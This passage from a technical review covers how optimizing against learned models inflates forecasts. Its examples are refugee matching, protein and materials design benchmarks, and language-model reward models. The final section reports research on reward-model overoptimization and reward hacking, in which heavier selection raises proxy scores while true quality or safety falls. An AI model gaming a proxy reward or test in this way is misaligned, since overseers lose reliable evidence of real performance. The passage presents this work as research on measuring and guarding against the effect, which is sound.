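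where $\hat v - v$ is now the error that remains after averaging over training samples. A held-out test averages errors over the actions of the old policy, but this expression averages them over the actions of the new one. Splitting the data removes the part that comes from noise. If the model overestimates the canal path in every sample, a second model of the same kind trained on the other half of the data will do the same.

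### Four common defenses

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examined how researchers defend such forecasts. A keyword search of ten years of the journal *Management Science* found 875 papers, which a language model narrowed to 111. The reviewers then read these and kept the 55 that estimated a model, optimized a decision with it and reported the improvement. In 53 of the 55, the reported improvement was a model's prediction, and in 35 of those it came from the same model that had chosen the decision. All 53 results are therefore vulnerable to the curse, but not necessarily wrong.

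Many of the papers gave no defense. Others cited the model's accuracy (25 papers), its stability across samples (19) or its calibration (7). Four used held-out data to train a separate model for evaluation. Bastani and colleagues sort the possible defenses into four groups: the model is accurate, stable and calibrated; the historical decisions were random; the model family includes the truth; and choosing and evaluating use separate samples. They then construct examples in which the defenses hold and the forecast is still badly wrong.

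**A misspecified model.** In the first example, one number $t$ between 0 and 1 describes the action. It could be the robot's speed as a fraction of its maximum. The true outcome rises in a straight line from 0 at $t=0$ to 1 at $t=0.99$, then drops to 0 at $t=1$, where the robot always loses the parcel. Past speeds were uniformly random and the data are unlimited, so there is no noise at all. The analyst fits a straight line through the origin, $\hat f(t) = \beta t$, and least squares gives

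$$\beta = \frac{\mathbb{E}[t f(t)]}{\mathbb{E}[t^2]} = \frac{(1+0.99)/6}{1/3} = 0.995.$$

The mean squared error is $(1-\beta^2)/3$, or about 0.003, so the model looks excellent. But the line is highest at $t=1$, where the predicted outcome is 0.995 and the true outcome is zero. Splitting the data doesn't help, because each half gives the same line.

**A regularized model.** The straight line could never fit the drop, so one might blame the choice of model. The second example removes this excuse. An agency sends refugees to city A or city B, and an individual trait $x$, normally distributed around zero, affects their outcomes. The true average outcome is $bx$ in both cities, with $b>0$, so no assignment can do better than any other. The model is

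$$\hat f(x,t) = \beta_1 t + \beta_2 x + \beta_3 tx,$$

where $t=0$ for A and $t=1$ for B. It includes the truth, with $\beta_2 = b$ and the other coefficients at zero.

In the past, almost everyone went to B. For these people $x$ and $tx$ are equal, so the data determine the sum $\beta_2 + \beta_3 = b$ but say little about each coefficient. Ridge regression, a standard way to stabilize such estimates, adds a penalty on the squares of the coefficients. The penalty is smallest when they share the sum equally, so both come out near $b/2$. The model then predicts $bx$ in B, which is right, and $bx/2$ in A, which is wrong. For people with a negative $x$, city A now looks better, and the optimized policy sends them there. The predicted gain averages

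$$\frac{b}{2\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.2\,b$$

per person, and the true gain is zero.

A second model trained on fresh data also divides the coefficient equally, so it appears to confirm the false gain. Bastani and colleagues prove that as the sample grows, the model's error can go to zero and its estimates can become perfectly stable while the false gain stays above a fixed level. In their proof, the share of people in A shrinks as the sample grows. If that share stayed fixed, enough data would remove the problem.

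The paper uses "calibrated" loosely. It calls both models well calibrated because a model can express confidence in its predictions, but calibration requires predictions to match average outcomes. In the speed example, when the predicted outcome is above 0.99, the true outcome averages only about 0.25. Such cases are 0.5% of the data, and the average calibration error over all speeds is about 0.012. The example therefore shows only the danger of approximate calibration in rare regions. A case like the opening one shows that exact calibration can fail too.

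### A simulation in which no policy can help

Refugee matching is a real application of these methods. In 2018, Kirk Bansak and colleagues proposed predicting each refugee's chance of employment in each location, then assigning people to maximize total predicted employment within each location's capacity. Published forecasts of the employment gain ranged from 22% to 75%.

Bastani and colleagues built a simulated version with 43 locations and with refugee characteristics modeled on the 2018 American data. Each person's chance of employment was the sum of a personal part and a location part. Suppose two people contribute 20% and 5%, and two cities contribute 25% and 10%. One assignment gives chances of 45% and 15%, and the other gives 30% and 30%, but both add up to 60%. When every location is full, every assignment gives the same expected total employment.

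The researchers trained three kinds of model on 33,000 simulated refugees and optimized the assignment of 1,000 others. All three models predicted gains that did not exist. Gradient-boosted trees, the method used in the 2018 study, produced a false gain of around 60%. A penalized regression and a type of random forest produced smaller false gains, but the ranking of the three models changed in other versions of the simulation.

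They also tried a check from the literature, which evaluates the assignment with models trained on random resamples of the training data. The false gain was at least as large as before for the penalized regression, smaller but still large for the boosted trees, and mostly gone for the forests. The simulation shows that this kind of evaluation can show large gains where none exist. Determining whether the published gains were real requires an evaluation that does not rely on the model's predictions.

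### Inverse probability weighting

Inverse probability weighting (IPW) evaluates a new policy using only outcomes that people actually observed. It applies the likelihood-ratio identity from the first section to a policy that recommends one action for each case. Let $g_i$ be the location the new policy recommends for refugee $i$, $A_i$ the location where the agency really sent them, $Y_i$ the outcome there, and $p_i$ the probability that the old procedure would choose $g_i$. The estimate is

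$$\hat V_{\text{IPW}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \frac{\mathbf{1}(A_i = g_i)\,Y_i}{p_i}.$$

The estimate counts only refugees who happened to go where the new policy would have sent them, and it weights each one's outcome by $1/p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability that refugee $i$ went to that location, $g_i$. Each refugee therefore contributes $Y_i(g_i)/p_i$ with probability $p_i$ and zero otherwise, where $Y_i(g_i)$ is their outcome in $g_i$. The average contribution is exactly $Y_i(g_i)$. The model's errors can make the policy worse, but they cannot make the estimate too high on average, because it doesn't use the predicted outcomes.

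This requires that the old procedure gave every recommended action a known, positive probability, and that its choices did not depend on hidden factors that also affect outcomes. One person's placement must not change another's result. The analyst must also choose the policy without using the test outcomes; otherwise, noise in those outcomes will reintroduce the optimizer's curse.

The drawback is that the estimate has high variance. If refugees were equally likely to be sent to any of 43 locations, only about 23 of 1,000 would have gone where the new policy recommends, and each of them would count 43 times. With an employment rate of 34%, the estimate would have a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points.

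The doubly robust estimator, also called augmented IPW, reduces the variance by starting from the model's prediction and using the matched cases only to correct it:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \left[\hat v(x_i, g_i) + \frac{\mathbf{1}(A_i = g_i)}{p_i}\big(Y_i - \hat v(x_i, A_i)\big)\right].$$

The second term cancels the model's bias on average if the probabilities are right, and averages zero if the model is right, so only one of the two has to be right, hence the name. The variance now depends on the prediction errors $Y_i - \hat v$ instead of the outcomes. For a yes-or-no outcome, however, even a perfect model leaves large errors, since a person with a 34% chance of a job either gets one or doesn't. In the example above, the standard deviation would fall only from about 12 points to about 10.

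Weighting would also reveal the danger in the opening example. If a fraction $q$ of all actions score below a given action on the agent's goal, taking the best of 100 makes that action $100\,q^{99}$ times as likely to be chosen as in a single random draw. Weighting the held-out cases by this factor would raise the estimated harm rate from 1% to 63% on average. But nearly all the weight falls on the few highest-scoring actions, so 2,000 held-out cases would give about as much precision as 40 unweighted ones.

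Bastani and colleagues conclude that the most dangerous situation is having a medium amount of data, which is enough to train a model that looks accurate, stable and calibrated but too little for inverse probability weighting (IPW) to reveal its errors. In their simulation, IPW was unbiased but too noisy to evaluate the assignments.

### Were the real gains an illusion?

Before publishing their critique, Bastani and colleagues sent it to the refugee-matching researchers, who then produced model-free estimates. In *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) reevaluated the original assignments for an American resettlement agency, using the same data and models as in 2018. The observed employment rate was 33.7%, and the estimated gains were:

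| Method | Gain (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own predictions | 13.2 | none given |
| IPW | 14.2 | −0.4 to 28.8 |
| Doubly robust | 9.6 | −4.5 to 23.6 |
| Doubly robust, with match rates estimated by location | 10.8 | 1.1 to 20.6 |

They found no evidence that the curse had inflated the original result. They attribute this to regularization, which can also make a model too cautious. If it pulls all predictions toward the average, the model may still find good assignments while understating how good they are. In the ridge example, regularization instead made the model predict a difference between cities where none existed, so it can make forecasts either too high or too low.

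The similar estimates are decent evidence that the gain was real, but the intervals are too wide to rule out a substantially inflated forecast. A true gain of 5 points would fit all four rows, and the model's forecast would then be more than twice the true gain. Across ten combinations of data, models and assignment procedures, the IPW estimates ranged from 1.6 to 20.7 points.

A randomized trial provides more direct evidence, though it took place in Switzerland and used a later version of the method. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,000 refugee cases from 2020 to 2023. Half received a recommendation from the algorithm and half received a random one, under identical quotas. Over three years, the algorithm raised the share of months in employment by 2.2 percentage points (95% interval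 0.05 to 4.33) from a base of 22.3%.

The original Swiss forecast was a gain of 11 points in the employment rate, but the trial found a gain of 4.6 on the closest comparable measure. The curse may explain some of the shortfall, but the trial also had stricter quotas and fewer predictors, and its first models used data from before the pandemic. For refugees placed in 2022 and 2023, the model predicted a gain of 3.0 points from the placements actually made, and the trial measured 3.9. For those placed in 2020 and 2021, the model also predicted a gain, but the measured effect was indistinguishable from zero. The researchers attribute this mainly to the pandemic's disruption of the labor market.

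## What goes wrong when designs are optimized against a learned model?

A resettlement agency chooses among 43 locations, and it has already sent people to them. An engineer designing a protein has far more options, most of which nobody has measured. Green fluorescent protein, which makes some jellyfish glow, is a chain of 237 amino acids. There are 20 kinds of amino acid, so about $10^{308}$ chains of this length are possible. A standard dataset records the brightness of 56,086 of them.

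Offline model-based optimization tries to find a better design from such a dataset alone. The engineer trains a surrogate $\hat f$ on a fixed set of designs $x_i$ and their scores $y_i$, then searches for the design that the surrogate scores highest. *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, a review of the field by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), compares this to active learning with zero rounds. In active learning, a laboratory measures some of the proposed designs after each round and retrains the surrogate. In the offline setting, it measures nothing until the search is over, usually because measurements are slow, expensive or dangerous. Inverse probability weighting can't check the result either, because the dataset contains no outcomes for the new design.

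### How the search leaves the data

The simplest search is gradient ascent. It starts from a known design and repeatedly changes it in the direction that raises the prediction fastest:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta \nabla \hat f(x_t),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. For proteins, the engineer first has to represent the amino acids as continuous numbers.

Here is an invented example with superconductors, which conduct electricity without resistance below a critical temperature. Two numbers describe each material. The first, $x$, has a standard deviation of 1 in the data. The second, $z$, is a mismatch between ingredients, and its standard deviation is only 0.1 because badly mismatched materials fall apart. The true score is $x - 10z^2$. A linear surrogate trained on 40 materials might come out as

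$$\hat f = x + 0.5z - 0.1.$$

The right slope for $z$ is zero, but a chance error of 0.5 is typical with 40 materials. The surrogate still explains about 98% of the variance in the scores of new materials from the same source. Gradient ascent with $\eta = 0.1$, starting from a good known material at $x=2$ and $z=0$, gives:

| Steps | $z$ | Predicted score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
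| 2 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 8.2 | −55.5 |

The first two steps improve the material. After that, the prediction keeps rising while the true score falls sharply, because $z$ has moved to values that the data never contained. A slope of −0.5 would have moved $z$ in the other direction and lowered the true score just as much, so errors in the slope don't cancel out. Rescaling $z$ would fix this example, but in real data the narrow direction can be a combination of many features.

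In *Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization*, Yao, Gardner and colleagues (2024) found a similar failure with molecules. The score rewarded oily molecules that are easy to make and have few rings. Only 6.7% of the molecules in the dataset had a ring, and 2.7% had two or more. The surrogate's root mean squared error was 4.6 on all molecules but 25.5 on those with at least two rings. An unconstrained search proposed a molecule with two rings, which scored poorly. Yao and colleagues suspect the shortage of ringed examples caused this.

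Better average accuracy does not solve the problem in general. In *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) review a proof by Balkanski and Singer about a class of convex functions with values between 0 and 1. An algorithm that can query these functions can minimize them quickly, and a model can learn them to any desired average accuracy from a reasonable number of samples. Yet no algorithm that sees only such samples can guarantee finding a point whose value is much less than 0.5 above the minimum. The samples are enough to predict almost all of a function's values well, but they don't reveal the few details that determine where its minimum is.

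Qian and colleagues also prove that accuracy along the path of the search is enough for convex functions. Suppose the true gradient is never larger than $G$, the space of designs has diameter $D$, and the surrogate's gradient is wrong by at most $\zeta$ at every point the search visits. With a suitable step size, the average of the first $T$ points is then within

$$\frac{(G+\zeta)D}{\sqrt T} + \zeta D$$

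of the minimum. More steps shrink the first term but not the second. The difficulty is that an engineer with only the dataset can't measure $\zeta$ on a path that leads out of it.

### Conservative Objective Models

One remedy is to train the surrogate so that it gives low scores to the designs a search would otherwise exploit. The standard reference for this approach is Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*. Their method, COMs for short, is a form of pessimism, and its training alternates between two steps:

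1. Take designs from the dataset and run 50 steps of gradient ascent from each on the current surrogate. The endpoints are called adversarial inputs, because the surrogate may greatly overestimate them.
2. Update the surrogate to reduce the loss

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(\hat f(x)-y)^2\big] + \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{adv}}[\hat f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[\hat f(x)]\Big).$$

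The first part is the ordinary prediction error, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. One term of the penalty lowers the predictions at the adversarial inputs, and the other raises them at the real data, because otherwise the surrogate would also underestimate familiar designs. The final search starts from the best design in the dataset and again takes 50 steps, to stay in the region where the penalty applied.

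For a linear surrogate with uncorrelated features, the effect is easy to calculate. Fifty steps move a design by $50\eta$ times the vector of slopes, so steep slopes cause a large penalty. Setting the gradient of the loss to zero, with the adversarial inputs held fixed during each update, gives the new slope for feature $j$:

$$\beta_j = \hat\beta_j\,\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sigma_j^2 + 50\,\alpha\eta},$$

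where $\hat\beta_j$ is the slope without the penalty and $\sigma_j^2$ is the feature's variance in the data. This has the same form as the shrinkage formula for noisy estimates, and it shrinks a slope most where the data vary least. In the superconductor example with $\alpha = 0.02$, the slope for $x$ falls only from 1 to 0.91, but the slope for $z$ falls from 0.5 to 0.045. After 50 steps the predicted score is 5.9 and the true score is 6.0.

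Trabucco and colleagues prove that, if $\alpha$ is large enough, their method's average prediction at the adversarial inputs is no higher than the average true score of those inputs. The proof assumes that the true function and the surrogate both have bounded slopes, with a sufficiently higher bound for the surrogate. It also assumes that the network learns as the theory of very wide networks describes, that the ascent includes some random noise, and that training continues to its limit.

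The proof is weaker than the claim in the paper's introduction that COMs never overestimate designs near the data. It covers an average over many starting points, whereas the final search starts from the best one. The bound for that search must be loosened by an amount that depends on how far its endpoint lies from those of the other searches. How large $\alpha$ must be also depends on the true function, which nobody can query.

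In practice, the algorithm adjusts $\alpha$ to limit the gap between the two averages in the penalty. With scores rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, the limit is 0.5 for continuous designs and 2 for discrete ones. Trabucco and colleagues report that these two values worked across all their tasks, which they could check because they had the true scores. Limiting the gap doesn't guarantee that $\alpha$ is large enough for the proof to apply.

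### Results on Design-Bench

Design-Bench is a collection of design tasks with a way to score any proposed design, but methods may not use this scoring during the search. Each method usually proposes 128 designs. Scores run from 0 for the worst design in a larger, partly hidden dataset to 1 for the best, though new designs can score below 0 or above 1.

Scored by the best of its 128 designs, COMs averaged 0.985 over seven tasks. The next best method, gradient ascent on the mean of several ordinary surrogates, averaged 0.852. About half of this lead came from one task, Hopper, where a design is the set of 5,126 weights of a neural network that controls a hopping robot.

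The median of the 128 designs is more informative for someone who can try only one. Averaged over all tasks it was 0.590 for COMs, and 0.574 for the runner-up. These are the medians on five of the tasks:

| Task | Best design in the data | Ordinary gradient ascent | COMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (robot shape) | 0.565 | 0.134 | 0.519 |
| D'Kitty (robot shape) | 0.884 | 0.509 | 0.885 |
| Hopper (robot controller) | 1.000 | 0.092 | 0.375 |
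| Superconductor (critical temperature) | 0.399 | 0.476 | 0.386 |
| TF-Bind-8 (DNA that binds a protein) | 0.439 | 0.609 | 0.497 |

On the three robot tasks, ordinary ascent usually produced designs far worse than the best known one. COMs prevented most of this damage, but its typical design rarely improved on the data. On the last two tasks, COMs did worse than ordinary ascent because of its caution.

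Kim and colleagues also criticize those two tasks. The "true" scores for superconductors come from another learned model, so a bold search may be exploiting that model's errors too. TF-Bind-8 has only $4^8 = 65{,}536$ possible sequences, about half of which are in the dataset, and Kim and colleagues consider it too easy a task to separate good methods from simple ones. The evidence that caution reduces performance is therefore weaker than the evidence that it prevents failures.

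Counting only the best of 128 designs also rewards methods whose designs vary widely in quality. By this measure, CMA-ES, an evolutionary search, had the highest average score on Ant among the older methods (1.214), but its median design scored −0.045.

### Keeping the search near the data

Yao and colleagues leave the surrogate unchanged and restrict the search. They train a second network, the source critic $c$, to give higher scores to designs from the dataset than to newly generated ones. The search must then solve

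$$\max_x \hat f(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[c],$$

so a new design must look at least as typical of the data as the average recorded design does. To make this practical, the algorithm replaces the constraint with a penalty, and maximizes

$$\hat f(x) - \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[c] - c(x)\big).$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the search is the ordinary one. With a very large $\lambda$, it only imitates the data. The method recalculates $\lambda$ during the search by trying 200 values. For each value, it looks among random candidates for a point where the pulls of the surrogate and the critic nearly balance. It then keeps the value that gives the best bound on the constrained problem.

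Yao and colleagues compared the method with 14 others on eight tasks. Their main version, GABO, combines the critic with Bayesian optimization, which uses a model of the objective to choose which designs to try next. When each run proposed one design, GABO had the best average rank, 3.8, ahead of COMs at 5.5. Its average score exceeded the best score in the dataset on six of the eight tasks. The researchers also tried fixed values of $\lambda$, and none was best on every task.

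Even when $\lambda$ is adapted, researchers still have to choose how cautious to be when they set the constraint. Here it requires designs to be as typical as the average one. A stricter or looser standard would give different designs, and researchers can't tell from the dataset which standard would give the best one.

### Generating designs from a desired score

A third approach reverses the prediction. A generative model learns which designs go with which scores, and the engineer asks it for a design with a high score. By Bayes' rule,

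$$p(x \mid y) \propto p(x)\,p(y \mid x),$$

so a good answer must be both plausible as a design, $p(x)$, and likely to have the requested score, $p(y \mid x)$. Kim and colleagues divide these methods into inverse ones, which learn $p(x \mid y)$ directly, and forward ones, which use a surrogate for $p(y \mid x)$ to guide a general model of designs.

Model inversion networks (MINs) are an inverse method in which one network turns random noise and a score into a design, and a second is trained to distinguish these designs from real ones with that score. Training gives extra weight to high scores. To produce a new design, MINs adjust the noise until a separate surrogate predicts roughly the requested score. DDOM, a later method, uses a diffusion model, which turns noise into a design in many small steps. At each step, DDOM compares the change the model would make with and without the requested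 score, and increases the difference.

These methods tend to produce plausible designs, but the data contain few high-scoring examples and none above the recorded maximum, so asking for a score above that maximum is also extrapolation. Forward methods can exploit the surrogate's errors too, as gradient ascent does. In the 2021 tests, the median MINs design beat the best recorded design on Ant (0.618 against 0.565) and barely beat it on D'Kitty, but scored below it on the superconductor and DNA tasks.

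### Which methods hold up?

Qian and colleagues compared 25 methods on five Design-Bench tasks in September 2026. The table gives the average rank of some of them over all five tasks, and the average score of the best of 128 designs on two:

| Method | Average rank | Ant | Superconductor |
|---|---|---|---|
| UGTL | 3.1 | 0.958 | 0.535 |
| Learning to rank | 4.8 | 0.920 | 0.509 |
| COMs | 10.3 | 0.916 | 0.460 |
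| Ordinary gradient ascent | 12.0 | 0.273 | 0.510 |
| MINs | 14.0 | 0.906 | 0.464 |
| DDOM | 15.8 | 0.908 | 0.452 |
| GABO | 21.1 | 0.038 | 0.374 |

UGTL, Qian and colleagues' own method, links recorded designs into short paths of improvement, trains a diffusion model on the paths, and generates continuations meant to end at 1.3 or 1.5 times the best recorded score. Learning to rank, from the same research group, trains the surrogate to put designs in the right order rather than predict their exact scores.

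A theoretical result supports training surrogates to rank designs. Ma and Zhao (2026) prove in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* that a surrogate's choice is within $\varepsilon$ of the best option in every possible pool if and only if the surrogate never reverses the order of two designs whose true values differ by more than $\varepsilon$. But a surrogate that learns the order of recorded designs may still misrank new ones.

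GABO ranked first in its own paper and near the bottom here, mainly because the tasks and competitors changed. The results hardly conflict, since GABO scored similarly on the two tasks the papers share: 0.954 and 0.926 on TF-Bind-8, and 0.72 in both papers on D'Kitty, which is below the best recorded design's score. COMs, GABO and UGTL each had the best overall result in the paper that introduced them, so UGTL's lead needs to be confirmed by another group on other tasks.

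Average ranks also don't show how badly a method can fail. Ordinary ascent ranks less than two places behind COMs on average, but on Ant its best design scored about half as much as the best one in the data. On all five tasks, COMs's best design beat the best one in the data. For an engineer who must avoid bad designs, this consistency is a better reason to choose COMs than its average rank.

### Setting the amount of caution

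A cautious search gives up some discoveries to avoid failures, and the right amount of caution depends partly on how many designs the laboratory can test. In the molecule task, the best recorded score was 11.3. With one test per run, unconstrained Bayesian optimization averaged −52.5 and GABO, the more cautious method, averaged 21.3, though both varied widely between runs. With 128 tests, the unconstrained search averaged 135.3 and GABO 122.1. A laboratory that can discard 127 failed designs may prefer the unconstrained search, but an agent that acts on its first choice can't discard any.

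Even for a known number of tests, the right strength is hard to find. These are the results for the superconductor example after 50 steps, with different strengths of the COMs penalty:

| Penalty $\alpha$ | Held-out squared error | Predicted score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.023 | 8.2 | −55.5 |
| 0.002 | 0.021 | 7.1 | −8.7 |
| 0.02 | 0.028 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.1 | 2.5 |

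An engineer working offline can see every column except the last. The predicted score falls steadily as the penalty grows and does not show where the true score peaks. Held-out error is lowest at $\alpha = 0.002$, but that setting produces a design with a true score of −8.7. Of the five settings, the one with the best true score has a higher held-out error because the penalty makes the surrogate slightly worse on ordinary materials.

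The same problem affects the step size and the number of steps. Trabucco and colleagues found that ordinary ascent could do well with the right hand-picked number of steps, but soon got worse with more. COMs were much less sensitive to this number. Kim and colleagues discuss a proposal to hold back a validation set, but this may remove some of the best designs from the training data. Holding back the top designs would test whether a method can find designs as good as the best known ones, but not whether its predictions are accurate for better designs.

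Ma and Zhao show how much testing it would take to verify that a surrogate is conservative. Suppose the surrogate overestimates at most a fraction $p$ of candidates from some source by more than $\tau$. If an engineer screens $N$ candidates from that source and picks one by predicted value, its true value is no more than $\tau$ below the prediction with probability at least $1 - Np$. To guarantee a probability of 95% with 1,000 candidates, $p$ must be at most 1 in 20,000. Confirming such a low rate with 95% confidence requires measuring about 60,000 randomly drawn candidates and finding no overestimate of more than $\tau$. That is more proteins than were measured for the fluorescence dataset. The guarantee also doesn't extend to gradient ascent, which can produce designs that random sampling from the source almost never would.

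## How does the error grow as the search gets stronger?

A language model can easily write thousands of answers to one question, which makes it convenient for measuring what happens as a search gets stronger. The predictor here is a reward model, which scores answers and usually learns from pairs of answers that people have compared. Developers use it to pick the highest-scoring answer, or to tune the language model with reinforcement learning so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In both cases, KL divergence measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's.

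### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling draws $n$ independent answers from the base policy and returns the one with the highest score. As in the earlier example with 100 candidates, this makes an answer $n u^{n-1}$ times as likely as a single draw does, where $u$ is the share of the base policy's answers that score below it. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the winning answers. For a winner, $\log u$ averages $-1/n$, so

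$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This gives 0.64 for $n=4$, 1.84 for $n=16$ and 4.55 for $n=256$.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers had treated it as exact. Suppose a model gives one of two answers, each half the time. Best-of-n can at most make the better one certain, so the divergence never exceeds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, but the formula's value grows without limit as $n$ increases. The formula is accurate if each possible answer is so unlikely that $n$ samples rarely include the same one twice.

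### The curves of 2022

The standard measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels were too expensive for the number of comparisons needed, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of them. They then optimized a GPT-3 model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

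The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the proxy score kept climbing. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, these formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how fast the losses build up. The formulas peak at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-n and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested it successfully up to $n = 60{,}000$.

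Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ barely depended on reward model size, so larger reward models gave a later and higher peak. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. Above that number, more data raised the gold score and reduced the decline. Using a larger language model hardly moved the peak. Reinforcement learning used much more KL than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score, so KL can be used to compare search strength within one method but not between methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model.

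Gao and colleagues explain the two terms using the classification in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people optimize it. The regressional effect occurs because a proxy is imperfectly correlated with the goal, so selecting for a high proxy score also selects for error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. The extremal effect occurs when selection leads to choices outside the range where the proxy tracked the goal. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher even when the extra text no longer helps. Gao and colleagues attribute the early gap between proxy and gold scores to the regressional effect, and the later decline mostly to the extremal effect.

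### More recent measurements

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on $M = 600$ to 300,000 comparisons and searched up to $n = 8{,}192$. The peak gold score grew very slowly, roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost equally well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula.

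They also derive a limit for normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$. For a policy with KL divergence at most $K$, the average gain over the base policy is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the chance that an answer in the data is relevant to a given prompt. The $K$ part has the same form as the earlier bound $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$ for the highest of $n$ noisy estimates, with $K$ in place of $\ln n$, and a similar calculation proves it. The other part holds because $M$ comparisons give information about at most $2M$ answers. Moving further than about $K = \log(pM)$ therefore cannot raise this limit, but it gives the proxy's errors more room to do damage. With $p=1$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the data part of the limit by only 37%.

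If a reward model's errors on the base policy's answers are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_e$, then any policy whose KL divergence from the base policy is at most $K$ nats has an average overestimate of at most $\sigma_e\sqrt{2K}$.

Khattar, Liu and colleagues studied a simulated robot arm that follows written instructions in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026). A physics simulator predicted the result of each candidate movement, and the researchers added errors to its predictions. One selection rule discarded every movement predicted to be unsafe, then took the best of the rest. With noise in the predicted positions of objects, this rule chose an unsafe movement in 95 decisions when it had 5 candidates and in 161 when it had 75. Some of this increase may arise because the rule takes no action if every candidate looks unsafe,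 which happens less often with 75 candidates.

More search still helped slightly on average. Across all 60 tasks and three kinds of simulator error, increasing the candidates from 1 to 75 raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0% and cut safety violations from 10.3% to 9.1%. An accurate simulator would have cut violations to 4.5%. In a group of tasks the researchers picked because it showed the problem clearly, safe completion fell from 82% to 70% as the candidates increased from 30 to 75.

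Automatic checks of correctness have errors too. Khattar and colleagues cite work on code in which wrong programs that pass the unit tests limit the benefit of more samples. For example, suppose that 10% of a model's programs are right and always pass, and that 5% of the wrong ones also pass. Among the programs that pass, the share that are right is

$$\frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.05} \approx 69\%.$$

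More samples make it more likely that some program passes, but a passing program is still wrong 31% of the time.

### Averaging several reward models

One common defense is to average the scores of several reward models, called an ensemble, so that an answer must fool most of them to win. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyze how much this helps. If $J$ models have errors with standard deviation $\sigma$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

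$$\sigma^2\left(\frac1J + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right).$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, five models reduce the standard deviation by 23%, and adding more models can't reduce it by more than 29% in total. For errors with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the upper bound on overestimation shrinks by the same percentage, but it still grows with $n$.

Disagreement between the models doesn't reveal the errors they share. If they all overrate long answers by the same amount, they give the same scores that accurate models would give if long answers were better. Afrin and Shihab prove that we can't distinguish these cases from the scores alone. We need outside evidence, such as human judgments or a reliable check of correctness.

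### Light and heavy tails

Whether strong selection eventually stops helping depends on how often very large errors occur. Let an answer's score be $U = V + X$, its true value plus an independent error. Suppose half of all answers are good, with $V = 1$, and half are bad, with $V = -1$. One reward model has normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. The other has errors of at least 1 that exceed any larger $x$ with probability $1/x^2$. (The errors of this second model have a positive average, but that raises all scores equally and doesn't affect the ranking.)

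To score 10, a good answer needs an error of 9 and a bad one needs an error of 11. Under the normal distribution, an error of 11 is so much rarer than one of 9 that an answer with this score is 148 times as likely to be good as bad. In general, the odds at a score $s$ are $e^{s/2}$, which grows without limit. For the other reward model, the odds are

$$\left(\frac{s+1}{s-1}\right)^3,$$

or only 1.8 at a score of 10, and they approach 1 as the score rises. The average true value of all answers that score above $t$ is $2t/(t^2+1)$ for $t \ge 2$. This is how the two models compare when an agent keeps only the top-scoring answers:

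| Share of answers kept | Average true value, normal error | Average true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 |
| Top 50% | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| Top 10% | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Top 1% | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.06 |
| Top millionth | 0.99 | 0.002 |

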